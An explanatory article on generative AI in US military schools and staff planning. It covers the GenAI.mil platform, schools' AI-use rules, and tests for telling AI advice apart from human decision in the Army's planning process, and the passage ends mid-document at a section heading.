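# Keeping AI in an Advisory Role in Military Education: Rules, Ethics Training and the Line Between Advice and Decision

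## What is military education, and how has AI entered it?

Professional military education (PME) is the schooling that officers and senior enlisted members receive throughout their careers, from staff colleges to war colleges. Some officers first attend a service academy, which is an undergraduate college. These schools teach many ordinary subjects, such as history, engineering and law, but they exist to prepare people who will make decisions that can get others killed and will have to answer for them.

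Since December 2025, American military students, like the rest of the US defense workforce, have had access to generative AI on an official platform. Their schools mostly encourage them to use it, provided that it stays in an advisory role, meaning that AI supplies information, criticism or options, and a named human judges them, decides and answers for the result. This condition is hard to apply because a student who asks for three plans, skims them and hands in the first has formally made a decision but barely judged the options. Most of the easily found written rules are American, though armed forces elsewhere run similar schools and have the same problem.

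### The ladder of schools

A service academy trains cadets, or midshipmen in the Navy, to become officers. The US Army's is the Military Academy at West Point, New York. The course takes four years and ends with a bachelor's degree and a commission, after which a typical new lieutenant leads a platoon of a few dozen soldiers. Cadets live under an honor code, a binding rule against lying, cheating and stealing, often with a duty not to tolerate them in others. (Most American officers never attend an academy. They come through training programs at civilian universities or through shorter officer candidate schools.)

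Roughly ten years later, majors and their naval equivalents go to a staff college, such as the US Army's at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. A general who commands a division of ten thousand or more soldiers cannot work out a plan alone, so a staff does most of the work. The staff studies the mission, the ground and the enemy, then writes several alternative plans, called courses of action, for the commander to choose from. It tests each one against what the enemy is likely to do and recommends one. Staff colleges teach officers to do this work. A staff officer therefore already has an advisory role, and an AI system that drafts courses of action is doing the student's future job rather than the general's.

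War colleges take lieutenant colonels, colonels and naval captains, usually with fifteen or twenty years of service. They teach strategy, which covers what a war is for, whether force can achieve that purpose, and what allies will tolerate. Graduates go on to lead large commands or advise generals and political leaders. The US Naval War College, founded in 1884, is one of several in the United States and also teaches a staff-college course.

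The work students hand in during a course has little value in itself. A plan to cross a river in a staff-college exercise, for example, will never be carried out. The instructor reads it as evidence of how the student thinks, and the student is supposed to get better by writing it. A good memo is useful in an office whoever or whatever wrote it, but a student who has an AI tool write one without doing the thinking misses the purpose of the assignment.

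The general name for this is cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool. It is not new and often does no harm; officers have long relied on calculators for arithmetic and checklists for memory. The concern is which work they hand over. A colonel who stops writing estimates may lose the skill (deskilling), while a nineteen-year-old cadet who has always used a tool may never acquire it (never-skilling). The cadet's loss is probably harder to spot, since there is no earlier performance to compare with. Banning the tools has a drawback too, because officers who first use AI on the job, under a deadline, will have had no practice in doubting it.

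### What generative AI and AI agents do

Generative AI produces text, images or code on request. In military schools, this mostly means large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A company trains such a model to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text, then trains it further to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The model answers a user's question piece by piece, with each piece depending on everything before it. Current models can work through long problems this way and look things up as they go, and they are often right where the user would have been wrong.

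AI models tend to give wrong answers in the same smooth prose as right ones. A lieutenant who is guessing usually sounds unsure, but a model gives little or no sign of it. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, described the output of these systems as "convincing but not always correct". An invented fact or reference is usually called a hallucination.

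An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps with little human direction. A chatbot might answer a question about one document, while an agent preparing a briefing might search for documents, discard most of them, compare the rest, then write and revise the briefing before an officer sees it. By then the software has made many small decisions, such as which reports to leave out, that a junior officer preparing the same briefing would have had to think about.

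### Two official names

Some American sources from this period call the Department of Defense the "Department of War". President Donald Trump signed an order in September 2025 that made this a secondary title, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). Changing the legal name would take an act of Congress, as Vincent noted, so both names are in use.

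The other term is "Super Intelligence". On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with it, which the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). In the technology industry, "superintelligence" normally means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. But Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, and that by December some agencies were using both terms on the same web page. A federal school's guidance on "Super Intelligence" may therefore concern only a chatbot that edits essays.

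That legal definition covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" toward objectives that people have set. Because it includes both advisory systems and systems that decide, it does not help a school tell them apart.

### GenAI.mil

The US military's main AI platform is GenAI.mil, a secure website that opened on 9 December 2025 and lets service members, civilian employees and contractors use commercial models. The first was a government version of Google's Gemini, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025). That day, workers saw a pop-up on their screens that read "I want YOU to use AI" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the whole workforce that AI belonged in their daily routine and "should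 be your teammate" (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). A department-wide AI strategy followed in January 2026.

"Teammate" is a looser word than "adviser". A teammate takes a share of the work, and the word leaves open which share.

GenAI.mil has the features of a commercial chatbot. Users can chat, upload files, get answers drawn from their own documents, run longer research tasks and return to old conversations, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). The platform handles controlled unclassified information, which Oliverio's *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) describes as sensitive government information that is not classified but requires specific safeguards. Officials plan to put similar models on the secret and top-secret networks.

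In its launch notice, the Department of War said that connecting Gemini to Google Search "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". This is plausible for questions that a document can answer, because the software retrieves relevant passages and the model bases its answer on them. But the department gave no figure for the reduction. The method also helps less when the software retrieves the wrong passage or when the question calls for judgment, such as whether an opposing commander will reinforce a bridge tomorrow. The department also offered free training to "build confidence in using AI", but students also need to learn when to doubt its answers.

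Two more models, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, from Elon Musk's AI company, arrived on 31 August 2026. One defense official, speaking anonymously to the news site Nextgov for *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for working with text. Lopez suggested that users could now get "a first, second and third opinion". The official publicity comes little closer than this to describing an advisory role. Students could easily miss that agreement among three models is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experts, because companies train their models on overlapping material.

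Anthropic's Claude was also due to join but did not. Vincent traced this to a contract dispute in which Anthropic wanted terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal judge called that step "illegal and baseless".

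Officials have promoted the platform mainly for office work. The Department of War described ChatGPT Mil as a tool for document-heavy tasks in "planning, policy, logistics, and administration". Staff colleges also teach planning, so the platform can do an officer's coursework. Schools cannot easily keep it out, because their students are offered access as service members.

How much people use GenAI.mil is hard to establish. About 80,000 people in the Department of War used generative AI before the platform existed. Two months after its launch, the platform had passed one million users, according to the department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. By 2 July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million, according to Kelley (2026) in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. In late September James Mazol, a senior research official, still put the number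 at 1.7 million out of a workforce of 3 million, so either growth had levelled off or the figure was out of date.

These are people who have used the platform at least once. Mazol said about half a million use it "pretty much every day", as Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. But in June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that one and a half million people were using AI every day, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Michael's number appears to be the count of everyone who had ever tried it. Another official figure, which Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, came out within days of Mazol's and conflicts with it, unless the two officials were counting different things. The 1.7 million figure has the most support.

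CDO Magazine reported that by May 2026, 1.3 million users had sent a little over 57 million prompts. That is about 44 each over five and a half months, or eight a month. Since a minority used the platform heavily, many of the others must have used it very little. None of these figures separates students from other users.

Personnel have also built many AI agents. Harper cited an official count of 100,000 by the spring, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) later wrote of "hundreds of thousands" built within the first six months. Neither count shows how many agents people still use or what they use them for.

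### AI in the schools

Military schools teach AI as a subject and use it as a tool. Beginning with the class of 2029, every first-year cadet at West Point takes AI105, an introduction to computing, cyberspace and AI. In CY305, another core course, cadets use generative AI on projects. They can also take a sequence in programming and data engineering or a minor in AI. West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* gives the academy's aim as producing officers who can "think, decide, and fight effectively" in a world with AI. It also describes "partnering" with AI tools in ways that improve cadets' ability to think critically, but it would take experiments, not a course description, to establish whether partnering has that effect.

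The Naval War College held workshops on AI for incoming students and for faculty on 30 and 31 July 2026. Koenig (2026), in *U.S. Naval War College students and faculty discuss uses*, reported that the faculty event began as a small exchange of tips and grew to 265 registrants, some from other military schools. Amanda Rosen, a professor who helped organize the event, said the uses included coding, role-play simulations, research, translation, editing and managing schedules. She said much of the appeal for beginners is "offloading menial tasks", but that the tools also make possible things that used to take too much labor or expertise.

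Whether a task is menial depends on who is doing it. Summarizing a long report is a chore for a colonel who has read hundreds of them, but it may be the very skill a cadet is supposed to learn.

### One student, one exercise

Suppose a major at a staff college has a week to plan a division's river crossing. She starts by uploading a doctrinal manual, a history of an earlier crossing and the exercise documents, and asks for a summary of each. She can also search for the department's policies if she needs them, since the CDAO is moving more than 50,000 defense policy documents onto the platform.

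When she moves on to drafting, she could write her own assessment of the enemy and ask the model to find its weakest points, or ask the model for the assessment and tidy up the wording. For the planning, she asks for three courses of action and the risks of each. Then she tells the model to play the enemy commander, describes her plan, and asks where it would strike. This last use is hard to fault, because few students have ever had a live opponent to argue with late at night.

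Suppose the preferred plan sends tanks over the northern bridge. The model gives the bridge's limit as 70 tons, but the engineers' annex, which the major read on Monday, gives 50. If she uses the model's figure because the rest of its answer was so good, that is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence or one's own judgment should have led to a different choice. The result is over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice. But if she catches the error, loses patience with the tool, and then ignores its correct warning that the lead brigade will run out of fuel on the far bank, that is under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. A school that teaches only suspicion could well produce more under-reliance.

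An instructor who finds the wrong bridge in a plan at least knows that something went wrong. But if the model got the bridge right, the instructor might not be able to tell from the plan whether the major copied all of it or questioned every line.

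## Where does helping someone think end and deciding for them begin?

A finished plan does not show how much of it an AI tool decided, so a school that wants to separate advice from decision has to look at how the plan was made. It could draw the line based on the stage at which the tool helped, who produced the core analysis, who is accountable for the result, or whether the human could have found out that the advice was wrong. Each of these tests catches cases that the others miss.

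### Stages and levels of automation

The best-known way to divide work between people and machines comes from research on automation in places like cockpits and control rooms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, a warning system might collect radar data with no human help but leave the response entirely to the pilot.

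Sheridan helped devise a ten-level scale of automation in the 1970s. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 2 it lays out a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before it acts. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first and informs the human afterward, either always (7), only on request (8), or only when its program calls for it (9). At level 10 it acts without reference to the human.

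A school could turn this into a rule that lets AI gather and analyze information but go no higher than level 4 in selecting a decision. Nearly everything a student does with a chatbot would be allowed. But the levels are a poor measure of influence. A tool that cuts forty possible plans to three and recommends none of them is at level 3, while one that shows all forty and recommends one is at level 4, even though it leaves the officer far more to choose from.

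Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and they wanted designers to judge it by its effects on workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. By that standard, even a tool that only gathers information can do harm if the officer using it stops looking for information herself.

### The Army's planning process, step by step

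Military planning also does not fit neatly with the stage rule's assumption that analysis comes first and the decision afterward. US Army staffs plan operations with the seven-step military decision-making process, which Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, described as a way to set the conditions for commanders to decide well. The 2016 version of the Army's field manual *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* laid out the steps, and the Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (2022) kept them when it replaced the manual's planning chapters.

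In the earlier river crossing example, the staff might use AI wherever it can. In the first step, receipt of mission, the staff receives an order from higher headquarters and collects maps, reports and its own current estimates. A model could summarize the order, but any summary leaves things out and could easily omit a restriction buried in an annex.

Mission analysis comes next. The staff works out what the order requires and what resources the division has, then proposes a problem statement for the commander to approve. AI could frame the problem at this stage. "How the problem is formulated leads to particular solutions", according to the Army's manual. If the statement is "get the division over the river by dawn on Thursday", every plan will be a crossing. If it is "stop the enemy from using the far bank", the staff might consider artillery, or a single brigade landing downstream.

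During the same step, before any plans exist, the chief of staff normally proposes criteria for comparing them and a weight for each, which the commander adjusts or approves. The Army does this early to remove a source of bias, since a staff that already had a favorite plan could pick criteria to suit it. AI could therefore weight the criteria long before anyone has two plans to compare.

Then the staff develops courses of action. Each has to be feasible, acceptable in its cost and risk, suited to the commander's intent, complete, and clearly different from the others. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) discusses COA-GPT, an experimental system from the US Army's research laboratory that turns a commander's guidance into courses of action within seconds. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, estimated that a human staff can typically evaluate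 two or three options, while a system like this can generate dozens. Someone still has to narrow those dozens to three, and if the software does that as well, it has rejected most of the plans before the commander sees any.

The fourth step is a war game, in which the intelligence officer plays the enemy realistically and tries to win. A model could play the enemy instead, but if it also wrote the plan, it may overlook the same things in both roles. In the fifth step the staff scores the plans against the criteria and recommends one, and AI could do both. Only then does the commander select a plan, change one or reject them all. The last step is writing the order, which a model can draft and check for contradictions.

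The formal decision is the sixth of seven steps in *Military Decisionmaking Process*, a 2015 handbook for staffs from the Center for Army Lessons Learned. The handbook's chapter on mission analysis is sixteen pages long, and its chapter on approval is two.

### A choice that turns on the weights

Suppose two plans remain after the war game. Plan A sends the division over the northern bridge, which is quick but exposed. Plan B uses a slower, more sheltered route downstream. The staff scores each plan out of ten, and higher is better.

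| | Speed | Safety | Total with speed at 0.6, safety at 0.4 | Total with speed at 0.4, safety at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 9 | 4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Plan B | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.8 |

With the first set of weights, plan A gets 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.0 and plan B gets 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2, so A wins. If the weights are reversed, B wins by 6.8 to 6.0. With equal weights, both plans get 6.5. Plan A therefore wins whenever speed is given more weight than safety. If AI set the weights, it largely determined the choice, even though the commander formally made it.

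The Army's manual lets commanders choose the plan with the worse total, and it warns planners not to draw conclusions from calculations with subjective weights. It suggests comparing plans one criterion at a time instead, which is good advice here. If one plan scores 9 for speed and 4 for safety, and the other scores 5 and 8, the commander can see what each gives up. Totals of 7.0 and 6.2 hide that trade-off and make the first plan look like the clear choice.

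The list of options matters as much as the weights. A plan C that scored 7 on both criteria would total 7.0 under either set of weights, tying with A under the first and beating B under the second. If the software had dropped plan C during the development step, the commander could not tell from the table. The scores matter too. If plan A really deserves a 1 for safety, its total falls to 5.8 and it loses even when speed counts for more.

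Staffs had this problem long before AI. Schropfer (2016), an Army captain writing in *Army Chemical Review*, gave an example in which two plans are ranked on four weighted criteria and the lower total wins. The first plan ranks first on the most important criterion, and the second ranks first on the other three. With weights of 6, 3, 2 and 1, both total 18, and the staff chooses the first plan because it does better on the most important criterion. If the top weight is lowered from 6 to 5, the totals become 17 and 16, and the second plan wins. Schropfer sensibly recommended keeping the top weight below the sum of the others so that one criterion cannot outweigh the rest, but in this example following that advice also decides which plan wins.

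Software can assign weights to outcomes in places where no one on the staff would think to look. According to Gallitelli, COA-GPT awards 10 points for eliminating an enemy force or seizing key terrain and subtracts 10 when a friendly unit is lost or retreats. In the score, losing a friendly unit therefore cancels out destroying an enemy one. A commander with no reserves and months of fighting ahead would probably not accept that trade. Gallitelli compared this kind of scoring to the American body count in Vietnam, which also turned a contestable idea of success into a number.

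### Who produced the core analysis

Another way to draw the line is to ask who did the thinking behind the choice. For the river crossing, that thinking is the estimate of what the enemy will do and the reasons for preferring one route. The analysis is the major's if she wrote those herself and used a model to look for flaws in them, but not if she only polished the model's wording. This test covers the weights, because they are part of the reasons. It also suits a school, where the purpose of the assignment is for students to do the thinking.

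Long conversations blur the line between helping someone think and deciding for them. Suppose a major writes that the enemy will stay on the far bank, the model flags that enemy engineers have moved bridging equipment forward, and she changes her estimate. A good colleague might have made the same point, and no one would accuse the colleague of taking over. But after twenty such objections, little of what she first wrote may be left, and it would be hard to say which objection made the estimate no longer hers.

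What counts as core also depends on the job. *Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) divides Pentagon staff work into five parts: a requirement, its assignment to someone, analysis, a deliverable such as a paper or briefing, and implementation. Canter wants agencies to ask where to automate rather than whether to, and fears that too much automation would weaken critical thinking and break the chain of human accountability. For a staff officer, analysis is most of the job. A general with a large staff rarely produces the core analysis, so by this test the general would rarely have made a decision. The test therefore suits students and staff officers better than commanders.

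### Who answers for the result

Armed forces find it most natural to draw the line at responsibility. AI advises, and a named human signs the plan and takes the blame if it fails. Gallitelli wants military doctrine to call AI a tool rather than a decision maker and to keep the commander ultimately responsible. Official wording on weapons has a similar emphasis. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" alongside the British "appropriate human oversight".

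Responsibility does affect behavior. An officer who may have to explain a failed crossing to an inquiry has a good reason to read the engineers' annex. But responsibility does not show where advice ended, because commanders are equally answerable whether they spent two days testing a plan or signed it unread, even if a machine made every choice in it. The incentive is also weaker in a classroom, where a bad plan usually leads to a bad grade at worst.

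### Whether the human could have caught the mistake

The remaining test is whether the human, with the time, information and skill available, could have found out that the advice was wrong. The model's wrong figure for the northern bridge passes this test because the major had read the correct figure in the engineers' annex. If the model had instead drawn on four hundred patrol reports to put the chance of a counterattack at 20 percent, she could hardly have checked that estimate before the exercise ended, so she could only have decided whether to believe it.

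Mackiewicz (2026), in *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, listed fabricated outputs and opaque decision processes among the weaknesses of battlefield AI, and noted that stress and time pressure also make human decisions less reliable. A fabricated report is the easier problem because an officer who has time can check the source, whereas an opaque recommendation may have no visible steps to check.

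AI is most attractive when time is short, but checking its output takes time. At Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, an AI system built courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of theirs were viable. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026), which reported these figures, noted that the trial lasted only two weeks and that the vendor had cleaned and organized the data beforehand. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. The system saved about 18 minutes, so a planner who spent 15 minutes checking its output would lose most of that gain. A plan counted as viable if it could work within limits such as fuel and the mix of forces. A person can check those limits against a list, but it takes longer to judge whether a workable plan is also wise.

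As the tools get better, humans will be able to improve on their advice less often, so a strict version of this test would forbid the most valuable advice. Commanders already accept weather forecasts without redoing them. The test also doesn't cover the weights. No annex gives the correct weight for safety, so checking could not show that 0.4 was wrong.

It makes sense, then, to treat facts and priorities differently. For facts, the most useful of the four lines is probably whether the person can catch a mistake. The human should set the problem statement and the weights, or at least argue about them before seeing which plan the weights favor, because there is nothing to check them against. Where the line falls will still depend on the person. A colonel who has planned many crossings can treat a model's answer as advice, while a cadet may be unable to do anything but follow it.

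### Does advice alone change the commander?

All four lines assume that a person's judgment stays the same whether or not AI is advising. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, denied this. They began with the ideas of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* is still standard reading at war colleges. He used the French term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp quickly, from incomplete and contradictory information, what matters and when to act. Some of this is talent, but commanders develop it through study, experience and repeated practice in judging for themselves.

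If so, a commander whose adviser regularly supplies the judgment gets less practice at judging. The commander keeps the authority to reject the advice but gradually loses the ability to tell when to reject it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat write that AI "reconstitutes rather than augments" command judgment, and they name three ways this happens. Automation bias leads commanders to defer to the system instead of using their own judgment. "Algorithmic monoculture" means that many headquarters rely on similar systems, which leaves fewer people who might notice what those systems miss. "Delegated infopolitik" means that political and ethical choices are built into a system's design, where the commander cannot see them. The 10 points for an enemy unit in COA-GPT would be a small example.

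Earlier papers had also drawn on Clausewitz. Johnson's *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (2022) argued that restricting AI to tactical tasks would do little to contain its effects at the strategic level, which counts against any rule that relies on confining AI to the lower stages of work. *We’ll never have a model of an AI major-general* (2023) went further, arguing that command requires abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation from scraps of evidence, and that machine learning can only generalize from past data. That argument now looks weak, because systems keep getting better at producing usable plans. The argument from lost practice, however, would hold even if the machine's recommendations were better than the commander's, and might then be stronger, since the commander would have less reason to practice.

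The argument is weakest in assuming that advice displaces practice. A commander could use the hours saved to war-game ten more plans and end up with better judgment. Experiments can show whether people defer to AI in a given task, but no one has yet spent a whole career with AI advisers, so the claim about long-term effects is still a prediction.

Human staffs, too, have always framed commanders' choices. A general who picks from three plans did not write them, and often two were never serious. Brender (2025), a retired Army major who has taught the planning process, wrote in *Risk-Decision Methodology* that staffs are used to producing one directed course of action "with two throwaways". Brender objected to the habit because the rejected plans ought to serve as backups and deceptions. But Brender's own method always weights risks to the mission above risks to the force, lets the planner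 decide by how much, and excludes anything hard to count, such as public sentiment or the enemy's resolve. A human staff using this method would shape the commander's choice in much the way people fear software will.

In *The Bureaucratization of the U.S. Military Decisionmaking Process*, Naval War College professor Vego (2018) made the complaint in full before generative AI was an issue. He counted eighteen substeps in the Army's mission analysis, and the commander's own intent was the fifteenth. Staffs prepared briefings for nearly every step, which would be unnecessary if the commander were involved. The Army had even named the step in which the commander chooses a plan "COA Approval" instead of "Decision".

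If a commander who picks from a staff's three plans has made a decision, then so has one who picks from a machine's three plans. The comparison is fair, but it does not do much to support using AI. Vego concluded that commanders had already handed over too much to their staffs, and thought that ideally the commander alone would write the estimate of the situation, with the staff contributing to it.

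### What differs when the adviser is a machine

*Change or Just Cheating?* (Devine and Graham, 2026) draws on an observation by the scholar Matt Woessner that military students will question their classmates but accept what AI tells them, a habit he called "strange deference". This is a teacher's impression, not a measurement. Still, a captain who knows that the logistics officer is always too optimistic can adjust for it, and few students know a model's tendencies well enough to do the same.

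A commander can also hear a human staff argue. Under the Army's process, the staff should report any significant disagreement about the recommended plan. Its members have reputations to lose, and some may have to carry out the plan. A model can produce a dissent on request, but the commander has to think to ask for it. A flaw in a widely used model could also mislead many headquarters on the same day, whereas a bad staff misleads only its own.

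The largest difference between using a model and using a human staff may be the effect on the staff officers. They learn to command by framing choices for a general, and some of them later become generals. So although human staff work takes some practice away from the commander, it has always given some to future commanders. If a model frames the choices instead, the commander may get equally good advice this year, but the majors who would have written it learn less.

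Machines also have advantages as advisers. A model gets no evaluation from the general, so it has no career reason to invent two throwaway plans. It can also repeat the comparison as often as needed. The major could ask for the totals under every set of weights and learn within seconds that the choice between A and B changes at a weight of one half. Few tired staffs would volunteer that. A student who uses AI to find the point where the answer changes is in a better position to decide than one who has no AI and accepts the chief of staff's weights.

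### When an agent does the whole staff process

With a chatbot, the major has to prompt each step. She takes the problem statement and asks for plans, then takes the plans and asks for a war game, and each time she may notice that something is off. She loses those chances with an AI agent that receives the order and returns with a recommendation. The agent is still at level 4 on the ten-level scale because it only suggests a plan, even though it has already framed the problem, chosen and weighted the criteria, discarded options and played the enemy in the war game.

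Small differences in judgment also add up. Suppose the agent makes five such choices, and the commander would have agreed with each one 95 percent of the time. If the choices are independent, the commander would have agreed with all five about 77 percent of the time. The final recommendation would not show whether the commander would have disagreed with any of the choices, or which ones.

Parts of this are already in use. Richards and Arrington described Agent Network, a Pentagon system launched in June 2026 that continuously scans intelligence and operational data and turns it into options for commanders within seconds. Humans still select the targets, but this is the stage rule again, and it leaves the framing and the sorting of options to the software. At Nellis, the vendor, rather than the planners or the software, did some of the framing when it translated the narrative material into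 a usable form before the software started.

The simplest remedy is to make the agent stop for approval. The Army's process already has suitable points for this, since the commander approves the problem statement, the mission and the criteria before the staff develops any plans. Vego wanted to get rid of most such briefings, which may be right with a human staff, but with an agent they could be the only moments when a person can still change the question. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) similarly proposes training officers through AI-supported planning exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection. Stopping uses up time the agent was supposed to save, and a hurried officer can approve a problem statement as carelessly as a plan.

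Richards and Arrington would divide the headquarters itself, using AI to shrink the part that produces information while leaving the part that coordinates and is accountable for it largely intact. They worry that a small staff would cope badly with a cut network link or the loss of a section chief. Shrinking the first part also creates a problem for schools, because officers have usually learned to coordinate information by spending years producing it.

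Some classrooms already have agents of this kind. Devine and Graham described one that students used to explore ideas and test their assumptions as they developed courses of action in a planning exercise. Afterward, the agent used a rubric to give them feedback on how well they had exploited its potential. A student might do well on that rubric and still not know when to overrule the agent.

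## What do military schools' rules on AI say?

Most school rules on AI deal with students using chatbots while writing papers, rather than with agents that run whole planning exercises. Schools disagree on whether students need permission and on how much they must disclose afterward.

### Permission by default

Marine Corps University's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the clearest case of permission by default. The policy letter, which the university's president signed on 1 June, lets students use generative AI in any setting unless an instructor or director has restricted it "in exceptional circumstances". This default applies throughout the university, which is in Quantico, Virginia, includes a staff college and a war college, and also teaches enlisted Marines.

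The main limit is that students may not use AI-generated content to replace their own "foundational analysis, critical thought, or expression". They may use AI to develop, improve and refine their work, and the university defines refining as improving the structure, clarity, grammar and style of something a human originally wrote.

This is close to the test of who produced the core analysis. The letter's glossary defines "chatbot", "hallucination" and three other technical terms, but not "foundational analysis", although a student's degree may depend on it. In the river-crossing exercise, the estimate of the enemy would surely count as foundational analysis, but choosing which reports to read beforehand might not, even though that choice shapes the estimate. "Expression" is also hard to apply. An AI tool that improves a draft's style already replaces some of the student's expression, and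 the letter doesn't specify how much is too much.

The letter urges the university's own staff to use AI to speed up administrative work, but sets a separate rule for them. AI must never be the "sole source" of truth behind an administrative decision, and staff must check everything it produces against official doctrine and policy, so asking a second chatbot would not be enough.

The letter's most unusual rule is that professors who want to restrict AI must justify the restriction in writing, in the syllabus or the assignment instructions. Instructors who don't restrict AI must still give guidance on it for every assignment, but they don't have to defend their choice. The justification must tie the restriction to specific intellectual or warfighting skills and show that it is essential to the rigor, ethical judgment and independent problem-solving that leaders need where AI is unavailable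 or compromised. A sentence such as "Students will write this estimate without AI because a battalion staff must still produce one when its network is down" would probably be enough.

On paper, an exception is easy to justify. The university defines an exceptional case as an activity whose main purpose is to develop unaided ability or establish a student's baseline, and a determined professor could fit most seminar papers under that definition. But a junior instructor may be less willing to call half a course exceptional at a university that has announced "accelerated GenAI integration".

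Faculty may also restrict AI on exams and other graded work meant to measure what a student knows. This permission comes right after the letter's requirement for written reasons, and the letter does not make clear whether exam restrictions need a reason too. Because much student work is graded, a professor who reads the exam exception broadly could avoid writing almost any justifications.

Requiring instructors to give reasons is still a good idea, because a student who knows why an exercise must be done without AI has more reason to comply when nobody is watching. The likely problem is that instructors will paste the same paragraph about degraded networks into every syllabus, even for assignments where it makes little sense.

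### The earlier Marine Corps rules

The 2026 letter canceled one from October 2023. Marine Corps University revised its *Academic Integrity* rules in May 2025, while the older letter was in force, so they give some idea of the earlier approach. Under those rules, assignments that students generated through "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT and similar tools did not count as original effort. Handing in a paper that AI had written was ghostwriting, a form of plagiarism, just as if a friend or a paid professional had written it. The word "unauthorized" suggests that students needed permission to use AI then, whereas now they may use it unless someone takes that permission away.

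The ban on ghostwriting is compatible with the new letter, which still refers violations to the university's academic regulations. The rules on help from classmates fit less well with it. Students may read and discuss each other's papers, but a student who rewrites a classmate's sentences or reorganizes sections may be committing academic dishonesty. The 2026 letter allows students to use AI to improve a paper's structure and style. Unless the university has since relaxed the older rule, students can get help from AI that a classmate could be disciplined for giving.

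### Seven levels at the Air Force Academy

The US Air Force Academy in Colorado (USAFA) has tried to be more exact about what counts as help. Its *AI Usage Policy*, a page for one engineering course, sets out the academy's seven levels of AI use. Suppose a cadet has to write an essay on whether Allied bombing shortened the war against Germany.

| Level | What the cadet may do | The bombing essay |
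|---|---|---|
| 0 | Use no generative AI | She reads the assigned chapters and writes the essay alone. |
| 1 | Have AI summarize or explain material, but write without it | She asks AI to explain the difference between area bombing and precision bombing. |
| 2 | Get initial ideas from AI, then write without it | She asks for ten possible arguments and picks one, that the bombing drew German fighters away from the Eastern Front. |
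| 3 | Write a draft independently, get AI feedback on it, and make the revisions herself | AI points out that her draft ignores oil supplies, and she writes a paragraph about them. |
| 4 | Have AI outline, draft or revise, then evaluate and rework the result | AI outlines the essay and drafts half of it. She checks the claims, cuts two and rewrites the rest. |
| 5 | Submit AI-written text, with full disclosure | She hands in an essay that AI wrote and states that it did. |
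| 6 | Use AI freely, normally without disclosure | She hands in the same essay with no statement. |

Cadets must acknowledge what AI did at levels 2 to 5, and at level 1 if the help later supports an assignment. Instructors are warned to think about the ethical and legal implications before choosing level 6.

The levels mostly track how close AI gets to the finished text, and are a worse guide to how much of the thinking it does. At level 2, AI can supply a cadet's whole argument before she has formed one, as long as she writes the essay herself. At level 3, she must write her own draft before AI comments on it. An instructor who cares mainly about cadets' judgment could sensibly prefer level 3, even though the scale ranks it as more permissive. The ten-level automation scale is a poor measure of influence for a similar reason.

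It is also unclear whether each level includes the ones below it. A cadet in a level 3 course might assume she can brainstorm with AI, because level 2 allows that, but level 3 requires her to create her own work "independently" before she asks for feedback.

The engineering course operates at level 2 unless the instructor specifies another level, and it adds its own rules. Cadets may have AI explain a concept, quiz them or interpret an error message. (Interpreting an error in a cadet's own code sounds more like level 3, because it is feedback on the cadet's work.) They may not submit code, calculations, diagrams or text that AI produced in whole or in part, even if they reword it. The course page advises cadets to treat AI "like a tutor, not a teammate", which is nearly the reverse of what Hegseth told the whole workforce when GenAI.mil opened. "Tutor" is the better word for a cadet who is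 still learning circuit analysis, because a tutor's job is to teach the student to do the work.

### When the syllabus is silent

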